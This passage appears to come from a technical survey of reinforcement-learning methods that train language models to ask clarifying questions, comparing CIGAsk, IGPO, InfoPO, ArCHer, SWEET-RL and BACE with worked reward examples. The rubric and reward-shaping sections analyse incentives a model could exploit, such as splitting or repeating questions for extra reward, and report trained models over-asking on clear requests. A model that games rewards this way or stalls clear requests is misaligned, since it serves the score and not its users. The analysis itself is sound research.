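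The measured effect also depends on which model continues the conversation. GPT-4o wrote the later replies in the stored training data, so a question's score reflects how much it helps GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B might ask the same question and then misuse the answer. Online training corrects this by having Llama write the continuations, although the scores become out of date as Llama improves.

Errors in the simulated user are harder to remove. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the amounts by which the simulation overrates each reply. Then

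$$\text{measured lead of B} = \text{true lead of B} + (e_B - e_A).$$

If the simulated user inflates the scores of both replies equally, the comparison between them is unaffected, but it can be skewed if questions and drafts are inflated by different amounts. In the document task, the simulated user can see the finished article it is supposed to want, and it is instructed to provide the necessary information when the assistant asks for details. A person with only a rough idea would give vaguer answers, so the simulation probably overrates questions. It may also overrate drafts, since a user who can see the target can give unusually precise corrections.

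Simulating more continuations makes the measured lead more precise but doesn't remove these errors. A developer can check for them by rescoring a sample of replies with a different simulated user, and with the model that will actually have the conversation. If the rankings change, the labels depend on the simulation as much as on the replies.

### Cheaper ways to look ahead

Most of the computation goes into generating new conversations for every candidate reply. Zhang, Bao and colleagues avoid this in DialogGRPO by storing pre-generated conversations as a graph. Each point in the graph represents the set of details the assistant has learned so far. Two conversations that uncover the same details in a different order lead to the same point and can share everything that follows. With six details, there are 720 possible orders but only 64 possible sets.

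A question's look-ahead score is the average result of several paths through the stored graph. The drawback is that the strong model that wrote the questions could see which details were missing, so the scores measure how well a question works when someone very capable asks the rest.

Kim and colleagues score a reply without sampling continuations. Their simulated user keeps a record of which wishes it has discovered, and a reply earns one point for each new one, minus a penalty for length. This method needs only the user's reaction to the current reply, but it gives no credit for helping the user discover a wish in a later turn.

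The simulation can be simpler still when a model plans ahead while talking to a user. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* simulates answers by looking up each candidate item's attributes in a table. On film recommendations, increasing the number of simulations per turn from 10 to 100 raised the planning time from 4.0 to 4.6 seconds and left the number of model calls at about 2.5. This method works only when the answers to the questions can be looked up in a table.

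Zeng and colleagues train the assistant itself to predict the user's reply before showing a draft, and to revise the draft if it expects a complaint. During training, the simulated user also reacts to the discarded drafts, so the assistant can learn from its wrong predictions. Removing this prediction training lowered the maths score from 79.6% to 77.8% and the coding score from 51.1% to 47.0%. The assistant doesn't make this prediction when it asks a question, so the method improves its drafts more directly than its choice of when to ask.

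Another option is to run each conversation once and learn which turns deserve the credit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second model to predict from the assistant's messages whether a conversation will succeed. Its prediction is a sum of contributions from each turn, $c_1, \dots, c_K$. In one version, turn $k$ then receives this share of the final reward $R$:

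$$R_k = R \cdot \frac{\exp(c_k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/\eta)},$$

where $\eta$ controls how unevenly the program divides the reward. If an opening question contributes 2 and two later replies contribute 0 each, then with $\eta = 1$ the question gets 79% of the reward and the others 11% each.

Wang and colleagues tested this on document writing and maths tasks modeled on COLLABLLM's, using Qwen2.5-3B and a method related to GRPO. Compared with giving every turn the same reward, their method raised BLEU from 37.4 to 44.8 and maths accuracy from 29.1% to 32.5%. When human experts picked the best and worst turn in 32 conversations, the learned credits matched 48 of the 64 choices, while random choice would match about 16. They didn't compare their method with sampling several continuations of each reply, so it isn't clear how much accuracy their estimate loses by using less computation.

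## Reinforcement learning over whole dialogues

COLLABLLM needs a lot of computation because it simulates several continuations of every candidate reply. A developer can instead let the model finish each conversation with the simulated user, score the result once, and train on everything the model wrote. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a typical setup. For each task, the program samples a group of complete conversations with a simulated user whose weights stay fixed, scores them by task success, and updates the model with GRPO. The user's messages and the tools' outputs stay in the history, but the training loss covers only the model's own text.

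Reinforcement learning over whole dialogues removes the fixed window. A question that helps ten turns later still gets credit if the conversation scores well, but every other message in that conversation gets the same credit, whether or not it helped.

### One score for every message

Suppose a shopper asks "What size is that jacket?" in front of four jackets, each from a different brand. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and each question costs 0.1. GRPO samples four conversations:

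| Conversation | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the brand, asks the price, answers correctly | 0.8 | +0.95 |
| Asks the brand, answers correctly | 0.9 | +1.05 |
| Guesses wrong | −1 | −1.00 |
| Guesses wrong | −1 | −1.00 |

The question about price is redundant because the brand already identifies the jacket. But every word of the first conversation gets an advantage of +0.95, so training reinforces both questions equally.

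Once the model always asks about the brand, the returns might be 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The conversation with the redundant price question gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. Training then discourages both the price question and the brand question in that conversation. The other three conversations offset the effect on the brand question, since 3 × 0.58 ≈ 1.73. Outcome training can therefore separate useful questions from redundant ones, but only by comparing many conversations that differ in which questions the model asks.

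Sometimes all four conversations earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. This does no harm if all four ask about the brand and answer correctly, but it is a problem if all four guess wrong, because a question would have helped. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) identifies both problems and adds credit for each stretch of the agent's work according to how the user reacts to it.

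Reinforcement learning can only reinforce questions that a model asks, so a model that never asks is a poor starting point. After supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' models asked no clarifying questions on PACIFIC, and their method adds separate rewards for asking.

Another remedy is to compare what different rollouts did from the same state. *AgentOPSD* (2026) describes one such method, GiGPO, which adds credit for individual steps by finding states that recur across rollouts. This suits an agent that keeps returning to the same web page, but Li and colleagues point out that rollouts of conversations rarely share identical histories.

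### A critic for each message

A critic can estimate how much each message helped without waiting for an identical state to recur. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train one that values whole messages. It has two parts. $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward if the model sends message $a$ after history $s$, and $V(s)$ predicts the average over the messages the model might send. Training moves them towards

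$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[Q(s,a)],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the history after the user's reply, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The advantage of a message is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

In the jacket example, suppose the model asks about the brand half the time and otherwise guesses. Once it knows the brand, it asks about the price half the time. With no discounting, a perfect critic would work backwards:

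- After the brand is known, answering is worth 1, and asking about the price first is worth 0.9. The average is 0.95, so the redundant question has an advantage of −0.05.
- At the start, asking about the brand is worth −0.1 + 0.95 = 0.85, and guessing among four jackets is worth −0.5. The average is 0.175, so the useful question has an advantage of about +0.68.

The two questions now get different credit even when they appear in the same conversation.

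ArCHer then trains the model token by token, with the critic's advantage as the reward at the end of each message. The critic values whole messages because a critic that valued every token would have to pass the outcome back through hundreds of steps, and its errors would build up. ArCHer's critic can also learn from old conversations, whereas PPO discards them after each update.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues tested this on games such as Twenty Questions, where the model must identify one of 157 words and loses a point for every turn until it does. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The policy was GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. The game also requires questions, so it tests whether a model can choose good ones, not whether it can recognize when a request needs none.

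CHAI, an earlier method, samples five messages from a frozen model and sends the one its critic rates highest. In a comparison with ArCHer, CHAI improved faster at first but often ended up worse, probably because its critic can only choose among the messages that the frozen model writes.

### Showing the critic the hidden solution

A critic that reads only the conversation must infer what the user wants, just as the policy must. Because the reference solution is available during training, *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives it to the critic and leaves the policy with only the conversation. The critic can then rate a question about empty inputs as useful because the reference code handles them.

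The main task is to write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a vague description. The model can exchange up to ten messages with a simulated user who has the reference code, and it succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests. Training uses 15,000 stored conversations and has two stages.

First, the program pairs conversations about the same task and marks the one with the better outcome as preferred. The critic learns to give the preferred conversation the higher total score. Its score for a single message is

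$$A(o, a, c) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid o, a^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid o, a^{<l}, c)},$$

where $o$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is a message of $L$ tokens, $c$ is the reference solution, $\pi_\theta$ is the language model that serves as the critic and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen original. A message scores well if training has made it more likely, given the solution. The pairs don't show how to divide the total among the messages. The critic has to work that out from what the better conversations have in common.

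In the second stage, which needs no simulated user, the policy writes 16 candidate messages at each point in a stored conversation. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on pairs with one message from the top half and one from the bottom half.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Functions that pass all tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained, must answer at once | 6.9% |
| Untrained, with conversation | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuned on successful conversations | 28.2% |
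| DPO on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the solution | 31.2% |

Without the reference solution, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO on whole conversations, a method that uses no critic. The full version of SWEET-RL also did worse than DPO when trained on 3,000 conversations, because the critic needs more data to become reliable. Without division by message length, the policy wrote shorter and shorter messages and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

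A critic with access to the solution can also favor lucky guesses. If the solution shows which folder a particular user means, the critic could rank deleting that folder above asking which one to delete. COLLABLLM's single-goal pairs have the same problem. The risk is probably smaller in programming, where a model would have to guess several details correctly at once.

### How to share out the reward

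Some environments give rewards during the conversation, for instance whenever the model uncovers a preference. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that crediting each message with only the reward it earned itself quickly made training collapse. In one of their games, the model asks yes/no questions to identify what the user is thinking of, and only the correct guess earns a reward. If half the conversations in a group succeed, the average return is 0.5, so a question that earned 0 counts as below average even if it led straight to the right guess.

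Qian and colleagues built eight environments, trained Qwen3 models on five, and tested them on all eight. They varied both the score of the whole conversation and the way each message gets its share. The conversation's score was either the plain sum of its rewards or a discounted sum,

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j,$$

in which a reward is worth less the later it comes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a correct answer on turn 2 is worth 0.90, and on turn 5 it is worth 0.66. Discounting therefore acts as a small price on every turn.

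| Credit for each message | Conversation score | 8B, all tasks | 4B, all tasks | 8B, IntentionGym | 4B, IntentionGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted | 0.565 | 0.527 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Its own reward, raised to at least 0.5 | Discounted | 0.534 | 0.515 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| Its own and later rewards | Discounted | 0.554 | 0.490 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 | 1.63 | 1.72 |

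Discounting improved the overall score for both model sizes, but giving messages different shares of the credit did not. Equal credit, the simplest scheme, worked best. None of the alternatives could distinguish a good question from an irrelevant one if neither earned an immediate reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these formulas than against crediting messages separately, which helped in SWEET-RL.

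The overall score also obscures how little the models improved at clarifying, since almost half of the 1,010 test tasks concern travel booking. IntentionGym, which the researchers kept out of training, is the environment that directly tests clarifying questions. It awards up to 1 point for each missing detail that a question covers. The untrained 4B model scored 1.74 on it, and the best trained version scored 1.81. With 40 test tasks, that difference could easily be chance.

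Starting with supervised fine-tuning on conversations generated by GPT-4o made a larger difference. Models that skipped this stage stopped improving early and at a lower level.

### Rubrics for the missing points

When the environment has a list of what it removed from a request, it can check each question against the list. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, train Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and mathematical questions. A larger model serves as both judge and simulated user, and the judge marks which missing points the latest message asks about. Before the last turn, a message earns:

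- −2.0 for giving a final answer too early
- −0.8 for a question that covers none of the missing points
- 0.8 for a question that covers some of them
- 1.0 for a question that covers all of them

A correct answer on the last turn earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and asking another question earns −2. GRPO trains the model on these rewards.

The researchers tested the model on AskMind, the part of their AskBench benchmark in which requests lack information. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model obtained every missing point before giving 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. In just 3.0% of cases, it asked an unnecessary question after it had them all.

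Some of the gain in accuracy came from answering better. On the original questions, which had no details missing, the model's average across the same four sources rose from about 56% to 74%. On the mathematics questions, though, accuracy hardly changed with full information (76% to 78%) but rose from 42% to 73% when details were missing. Most of that improvement must have come from getting the missing details and using them.

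Supervised fine-tuning on conversations from the same pipeline raised AskMind accuracy to 42.5% but cut the score on a separate health benchmark from 0.526 to 0.247. The model trained with rewards scored 0.606 on that benchmark.

The rewards create some odd incentives. If the program adds them up, asking about half the points, then the other half, then answering correctly earns 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.6, while asking about everything at once and then answering correctly earns 2.0. The formula also doesn't account for whether the user has already supplied a point, so repeating a good question could earn its reward again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other weights. The judge also adds noise. In 50 conversations, three judge models agreed 96% to 98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60% to 80% of the time on the scores for earlier turns.

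Every training request had something missing, and the model became less likely to answer clear ones directly. On a separate set of tasks, the share of clear requests it answered directly fell from 100% before training to 62.5% after. All the reported shares are multiples of one eighth, so the set may have included only eight clear requests.

### Four methods on the same task

These projects use different tasks, models and rewards, so their scores can't show which method is best. Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared several methods with one base model on their shopping dialogues from the SIMMC 2.1 dataset. The model gets a list of candidate items and can ask up to three questions about brand, price, size, customer rating or position. A scripted user always answers correctly. The rewards are the same as in the jacket example above.

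An oracle with access to the right item determines how many questions each case needs by repeatedly asking about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates. Of the 2,483 test cases, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two, and 48 either need at least three or can't be settled.

The untrained model mostly asked in the wrong cases. Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained it to imitate the oracle, then used the result as the starting point for GRPO, ArCHer and their own method, BACE. BACE trains only the component that chooses between a question and an answer. Here the frozen imitation model writes both.

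The last two columns show how often a method asked exactly as many questions as the oracle and then chose the right item. Results for GRPO, ArCHer and BACE are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Reward | Accuracy | Cases needing two questions | Cases needing three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.486 | 78.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Never asks | 0.584 | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitates the oracle | 0.938 | 99.0% | 85.9% | 47.9% |
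| GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

GRPO and ArCHer mostly lost reward by guessing before they had asked enough questions. In one case with eight possible jackets, asking about the brand left five, and asking which side of the scene the jacket was on left two. The imitation model and BACE asked a third question and chose correctly, while GRPO and ArCHer guessed between the last two and were wrong. Guessing between two jackets earns 0 on average, while asking a third question that identifies the right one earns 0.9.

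In one GRPO run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training cases. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more, and its reward had fallen to 0.881. Only about a tenth of the training cases need more than one question, so GRPO had few chances to correct this. Equal returns probably made the problem worse, because GRPO learns only from differences in return between dialogues on the same case. The imitation model already handled most cases perfectly, and GRPO made only 38 to 66 weight updates in a pass over 11,035 cases.

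GRPO's average may overstate its performance. On the smaller development set, its scores for deciding when to ask are consistent with four perfect runs and one that never asked, although all five runs asked on the test set.

### Why imitation was hard to beat

The oracle's choices are nearly optimal for this reward, so reinforcement learning can add little to a model that already imitates them well. A model that was always right and asked as many questions as the oracle, 0.43 per case, would get a reward of 1 − 0.043 = 0.957. The imitation model's reward was within 0.02 of that before any reinforcement learning.

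The imitation model also had better information to learn from. The oracle has access to the right item and the remaining candidates, so its labels give the right action at every step, while reinforcement learning uses only the result. But imitation needs many labels. With 150 training cases, the model was already good at deciding whether to ask, but it chose the right item in only 33% of a sample of cases that needed several questions. This rose to 71% with all the real cases and to 88% with 18,600 synthetic cases added.

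The candidate list makes the task much easier than handling real requests. When a request is clear, the list contains only one item, so the model can tell whether to ask by checking the list's length. All the trained methods scored almost perfectly on that decision, but this doesn't show that they could recognize an ambiguous request without the list. In the folder example, the assistant would first have to discover that two folders fit the request. The comparison mainly tests which questions a model asks and when it stops asking.

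### What the separate chooser adds

BACE's reward is only 0.002 higher than imitation's, and in the hardest group it handled about four more of the 48 cases correctly. BACE helped more with a weaker model. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained the imitation model without synthetic cases, its reward was 0.908 alone and 0.945 with a chooser.

The comparison with GRPO and ArCHer is slightly uneven. BACE includes a program that uses the user's replies to rule out candidates and passes the number left to the chooser. The other methods must infer this from the conversation. BACE's advantage may therefore come as much from this tracking as from separating the decision from the writing. ArCHer was also still improving when training ended.

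More than 99% of the chooser's decisions follow one rule, which is to ask while more than one candidate remains. A developer who already had the tracking program could write that rule in one line and skip the training. A learned chooser is more useful when the rule isn't obvious, for instance if users sometimes answer wrongly or some mistakes are worse than others.

Training the chooser took 18 to 19 GPU hours, compared with about 3.5 for GRPO and 5.2 for ArCHer. Short runs were unstable. Four repeats from the same random seed ended with rewards between 0.71 and 0.93 on the development set. In one longer-lasting pattern, the chooser swung between asking and never asking. After a full pass over the data, all five runs reached 0.940.

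A chooser also can't fix bad questions. In one case with 39 candidates, BACE asked about left or right, then top or bottom, then left or right again, and still had ten candidates left when it had to answer. The imitation model solved the same case with two better questions.

### Choosing a method

Imitation is the natural first choice when the environment can compute the right next question, as it often can for tasks made by removing details. It takes little compute, trains stably, and produces a model that already asks some questions, which reinforcement learning can then improve. But the model's behavior depends on the penalty for asking that the labels assume, so the developer needs new labels if that penalty changes.

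Outcome-only training suits tasks where a program can check the result but can't tell which question was best. The starting model must already ask questions sometimes, and the groups of sampled dialogues must include both successes and failures. A developer should run several seeds and report a separate score for tasks that need several questions, because a model can stop asking that many without a noticeable change in the overall average.

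A critic is worthwhile when conversations are long or impractical to keep generating, and there are thousands of them to learn from. If the environment has a reference solution, the critic should probably receive it as input. A list of missing points can do a similar job with less data if the judge applies it consistently.

A separate chooser suits a model that writes good questions but asks them at the wrong time. The developer also needs a reliable way to track what is still unknown, which is much harder for an essay than for a list of jackets.

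## Rewarding each question for the information it brings

A critic has to learn from thousands of conversations how much each message helped. If the environment stores the correct answer, a program can measure a question's contribution more directly, by checking how much likelier the user's reply makes that answer. The information-gain reward is

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t),$$

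where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and $h_t \setminus u_t$ is the same conversation with a blank in place of that reply. $P$ is the probability that a language model gives the answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The model doesn't have to write anything for this. The program feeds it the known answer and reads off how probable each token was, which takes far less computation than simulating several more turns.

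In the PACIFIC request for a company's operating loss carryforward, the user could mean 2018 or 2019. Suppose the model first gives each year's figure a probability of 0.5. It asks which year the user means, and the reply raises the probability of the right figure to 0.9. It then asks whether the user means the end of that year, and the reply raises the probability to 0.99. If the wording of the questions changes nothing by itself, the rewards are:

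| Question | Probability of the right figure | Gain | Gain × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which year? | 0.5 to 0.9 | log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 nats | 0.18 |
| The end of the year? | 0.9 to 0.99 | log(0.99/0.9) ≈ 0.10 nats | 0.03 |

If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the gain from the first exceeds the penalty and the gain from the second doesn't. A vague question would earn almost no reward. Li and colleagues show an untrained model asking for more context on this request. The simulated user just repeated that it wanted the operating loss carryforward, and the model then gave a wrong figure.

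### How CIGAsk builds its reward

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, is a version of GRPO in which the model can ask up to three questions before it answers. A frozen reference model supplies the probabilities, so the same reply to the same question earns the same gain throughout training. The gain compares the conversation with and without the reply, but keeps the question in both versions. The model therefore gets no credit for the wording of its question, even though "Do you mean the 2019 figure?" might make that figure more likely just by mentioning 2019.

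The program clips each gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats and multiplies it by 0.3. A question can therefore add at most 0.6 to the reward, or subtract at most 0.15 if the reply misleads the reference model.

A rollout without questions has no gains, so this reward can't show a model that it should have asked. CIGAsk adds a bonus at the end of each rollout, which depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous:

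| Request | Model asks at least once | Model never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares rollouts that start from the same request, so only the difference between asking and not asking matters. That difference is 0.6 in favor of asking when the request is ambiguous and 0.3 against it when the request is clear. Leaving aside the effect on the final answer, a model that thinks a request is ambiguous with probability $p$ does better to ask if

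$$0.6\,p > 0.3\,(1-p),$$

which means whenever $p$ is above one third. If the bonus also paid +0.3 for staying silent on clear requests, the threshold would be one half. Making the whole bonus larger would leave the threshold where it is. CIGAsk therefore leans towards asking when the model is unsure.

The program keeps the rewards in two streams. One holds the F1 score of the final answer plus the bonus, and the other holds the gains. It normalizes each stream separately within the group, using GRPO's formula, and then adds the two. The first stream applies to everything the model wrote in a rollout, and the second only where it asked a question. Here is an invented group of four rollouts on the ambiguous carryforward request:

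| Rollout | Answer plus bonus | Normalized | Gain × 0.3 | Normalized | Sum at the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, answers correctly | 1.3 | +1.37 | 0.18 | +1 | +2.37 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0.3 | −0.34 | 0.01 | −1 | −1.34 |
| Guesses right | 0.7 | +0.34 | none | none | none |
| Guesses wrong | −0.3 | −1.37 | none | none | none |

If only the final answer were scored, the lucky guess and the useful question would get the same advantage, +1. The bonus gives asking and guessing different advantages, and the gain also distinguishes the useful question from the vague one.

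Normalized gains always average zero within a group, so they reward good questions over poor ones but don't reward asking itself. A question that brings a little information can even lower the model's reward. If the two questions in the first example were the only ones in their group, the second would get −1 despite its positive gain. Multiplying the gains by 0.3 also has almost no effect, because the program then divides them by their spread, which has shrunk by the same factor. A developer who wants to compare a gain with a fixed penalty for asking, as in the first example, has to leave the gains unnormalized.

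### What each part contributed

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and 1,952 requests from PACIFIC, the collection of questions about company reports. Li and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time:

| Version | F1 of all answers | F1 of answers after a question | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
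| Without information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Gain scored by the changing policy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

Without the bonus, the model rarely asked, and roughly twice as many of its questions were malformed. Without the gain, it still asked about most ambiguous requests but answered less accurately afterwards. This is expected, because the normalization leaves the decision to ask mainly to the bonus. The gain mattered more for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Without it, that model asked roughly as often, but the F1 of its answers after a question fell from 0.633 to nearly zero.

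The model trained with the full method asks too many questions on this data. Out of every 100 requests, about 16 are ambiguous, and the model asks a question on about 14 of those and on 22 of the clear ones. Other base models did better with the same settings. Gemma 2 9B asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, and Zephyr 7B on 71.2% and 4.4%. The excess questions may therefore have more to do with Qwen, or with this particular run, than with the reward.

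F1 fell the most, to 0.607, when the policy scored its own questions, well below the 0.744 of the version with no gains. Li and colleagues explain that every update to the policy then also changes how questions are scored, so the same question earns different credit from one step to the next. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents that read evidence over several turns, uses a frozen reference model for the same reason. It adds that a frozen model makes the gains reproducible and that GRPO already uses one to limit how far the policy moves.

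All of these results come from single training runs, and luck seems to have played a part. Li and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 and got F1 scores of 0.702 and 0.703, compared with 0.795 for the bonus of 0.3. Changing the size of the bonus therefore lowered F1 more than removing the information gain did, which is hard to explain unless scores vary a lot between runs. The 0.3 run was also the best of the three on the same requests used for the main result. The effect of the bonus on how often the model asks is probably too large to be chance, but confirming the 0.05 that the information gain adds to F1 would take several more runs.

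### Whose probabilities, and of what

Other methods apply the same subtraction to different probabilities. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains search agents, which look things up on the web and can't ask the user anything. Its method, IGPO, rewards each turn for how much it raises the current policy's log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. A turn includes the agent's reasoning, its search and the results, so the agent can be rewarded for its own reasoning, which CIGAsk's comparison leaves out.

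IGPO also adds the gains of later turns to each turn's credit, whereas CIGAsk credits a question only for its own reply. In one IGPO example, an agent had to find the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. It first searched for the noblewoman herself, and the probability of the right date fell, giving a gain of −0.39. Two more searches found the mother and her birthday, with gains of 0.45 and 0.78. The first search looks like a mistake if judged by its own gain, but its credit is 0.84 once the later gains are added, before any normalization. A clarifying question can work the same way if its reply becomes useful only after the user answers a second question.

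Averaged over seven sets of questions, the F1 scores were:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The gains help most when all the rollouts in a group fail, because GRPO then has no differences in outcome to compare. Computing them made a training step less than 0.02% slower. The program places copies of the answer after the conversation and lets each copy attend only to the turns up to a different point, so it can score every turn in a single pass.

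IGPO scores the gains with the changing policy and still improves on GRPO. Deng and colleagues also use the model in training as the scorer. In CIGAsk's ablation, however, the run with the changing scorer went badly. The policy's beliefs may drift by different amounts in search and clarification, or the CIGAsk run may have gone badly for some other reason.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, leave the correct answer out of the gain and measure how much a reply affects what the model does next. Write $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the model's next message. The reward for the question before it is

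$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t \setminus u_t, y_{<k})\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and the text "No information found" stands in for the missing reply. Suppose a user wants a flight next week, the model asks where they are leaving from, and the user says Boston. If the model then searches for flights from Boston, the question earns a gain, because the model would hardly have written "Boston" without the reply.

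InfoPO combines this gain with the task reward. A gate sets the weight of the gain according to how much the task rewards in a group differ:

$$\hat{A} = A^{\text{task}} + \beta\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s}{T}\right) A^{\text{info}}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the group, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $T$ are constants. When every rollout gets the same task reward, $s$ is 0 and the gate is 0.5. When half the rollouts succeed, $s$ is 0.5, and the gate falls to 0.12 if $T$ is, for example, 0.25.

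Early in training, groups with identical rewards made up 31% to 42% of the groups on the eight environments from UserRL and on SWEET-RL's programming task, and 76% to 81% on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark with long conversations. InfoPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score across all three from 0.267 to 0.455, while the best of three other reinforcement learning methods reached 0.410. Training took about 1.6 times as long as it would have without the information gains.

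The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Whose probabilities | Of what | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk, Li and colleagues | A frozen reference model's | The correct answer | The user's reply |
| IGPO, Wang, Dai and colleagues | The current policy's | The correct answer | The whole turn, with the agent's reasoning |
| InfoPO, Kong and colleagues | The current policy's | The policy's own next message | The user's reply |

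### What the gains add up to

Extra rewards along the way can lead a model to pursue them at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a developer can add rewards without changing which policy is best. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ should have the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

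where $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form can make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the environment.

Information gain fits this form if the potential is the log-probability of the correct answer and there is no discounting. The gains over a conversation then add up to the final belief minus the initial one. In the carryforward example,

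$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + \log\frac{0.99}{0.9} = \log\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx 0.68.$$

When each question is rewarded for the information it brings, a model can't increase its total reward by splitting one good question into three smaller ones or by repeating a question. A flat bonus for each question would reward the model for doing both.

The initial belief is the same for every rollout on a request, so it can't affect which policy is best. But the final belief depends on which questions the policy asked. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this matters in tasks that end, as conversations do. After $N$ steps, the total with the extra rewards is

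$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $U$ is the original total. In his example, one ending pays 100 and has a potential of 10, while another pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Unless the discounting is very steep, the extra reward makes the worthless ending look better.

The same can happen on a smaller scale with questions. Suppose a right answer to the carryforward request earns 1, each question costs 0.1, and the model is right as often as its probabilities suggest. The gains have a weight of 0.3, without normalization:

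| Policy | Answer minus price | With the gains added | With the final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Asks the first question | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Asks both questions | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The second question raises accuracy by 9 percentage points, which adds 0.09 to the reward, so the model should skip it when the penalty per question is 0.10. Rewarding information gain adds another 0.03 for the same improvement, which makes asking both questions the best policy. The developer's penalty therefore no longer limits the model to questions that raise accuracy by more than 10 points.

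Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero when the conversation ends. The final answer then earns $0 - \log P$, which is 0.11 nats after one question and 0.01 after two. Every policy receives the same total, $-\log 0.5$, which restores the original ranking. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents with a potential of this kind, the correct answer's log-likelihood under a teacher model, and presents the resulting guidance as policy-invariant. By Grześ's argument, that requires the potential to be zero, or at least equal, at every ending.

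IGPO doesn't discount its gains, so before normalization they add up to the total change in the model's belief in the correct answer. This amounts to a bonus for ending with a strong belief in that answer. Normalization then subtracts the group's average gain from each turn's gain, which partly offsets the incentive to continue. If the average is positive, an extra turn raises the total reward only when its gain is above average.

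CIGAsk departs further from the safe form. It doesn't add up the gains over the conversation, and it penalizes losses less than it rewards gains. Suppose a misleading reply lowers the reference model's probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.05, and the next reply restores it. The changes of −2.3 and +2.3 nats would cancel, but clipping turns them into −0.5 and +2.0. The two replies therefore receive a total reward of 1.5 nats, or 0.45 at a weight of 0.3, even though the probability ends where it started. The policy has few chances to exploit this when the simulated user is truthful, but it would have more with one that often misstates its intent, as the smallest simulator did in Li and colleagues' audit.

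### Information that doesn't help

A reply can carry a lot of information without helping with the task. If a travel assistant asks which language to use and the user says French, every word of the assistant's next message changes. InfoPO's formula would give that question a large gain, although the assistant still doesn't know where the user wants to go.

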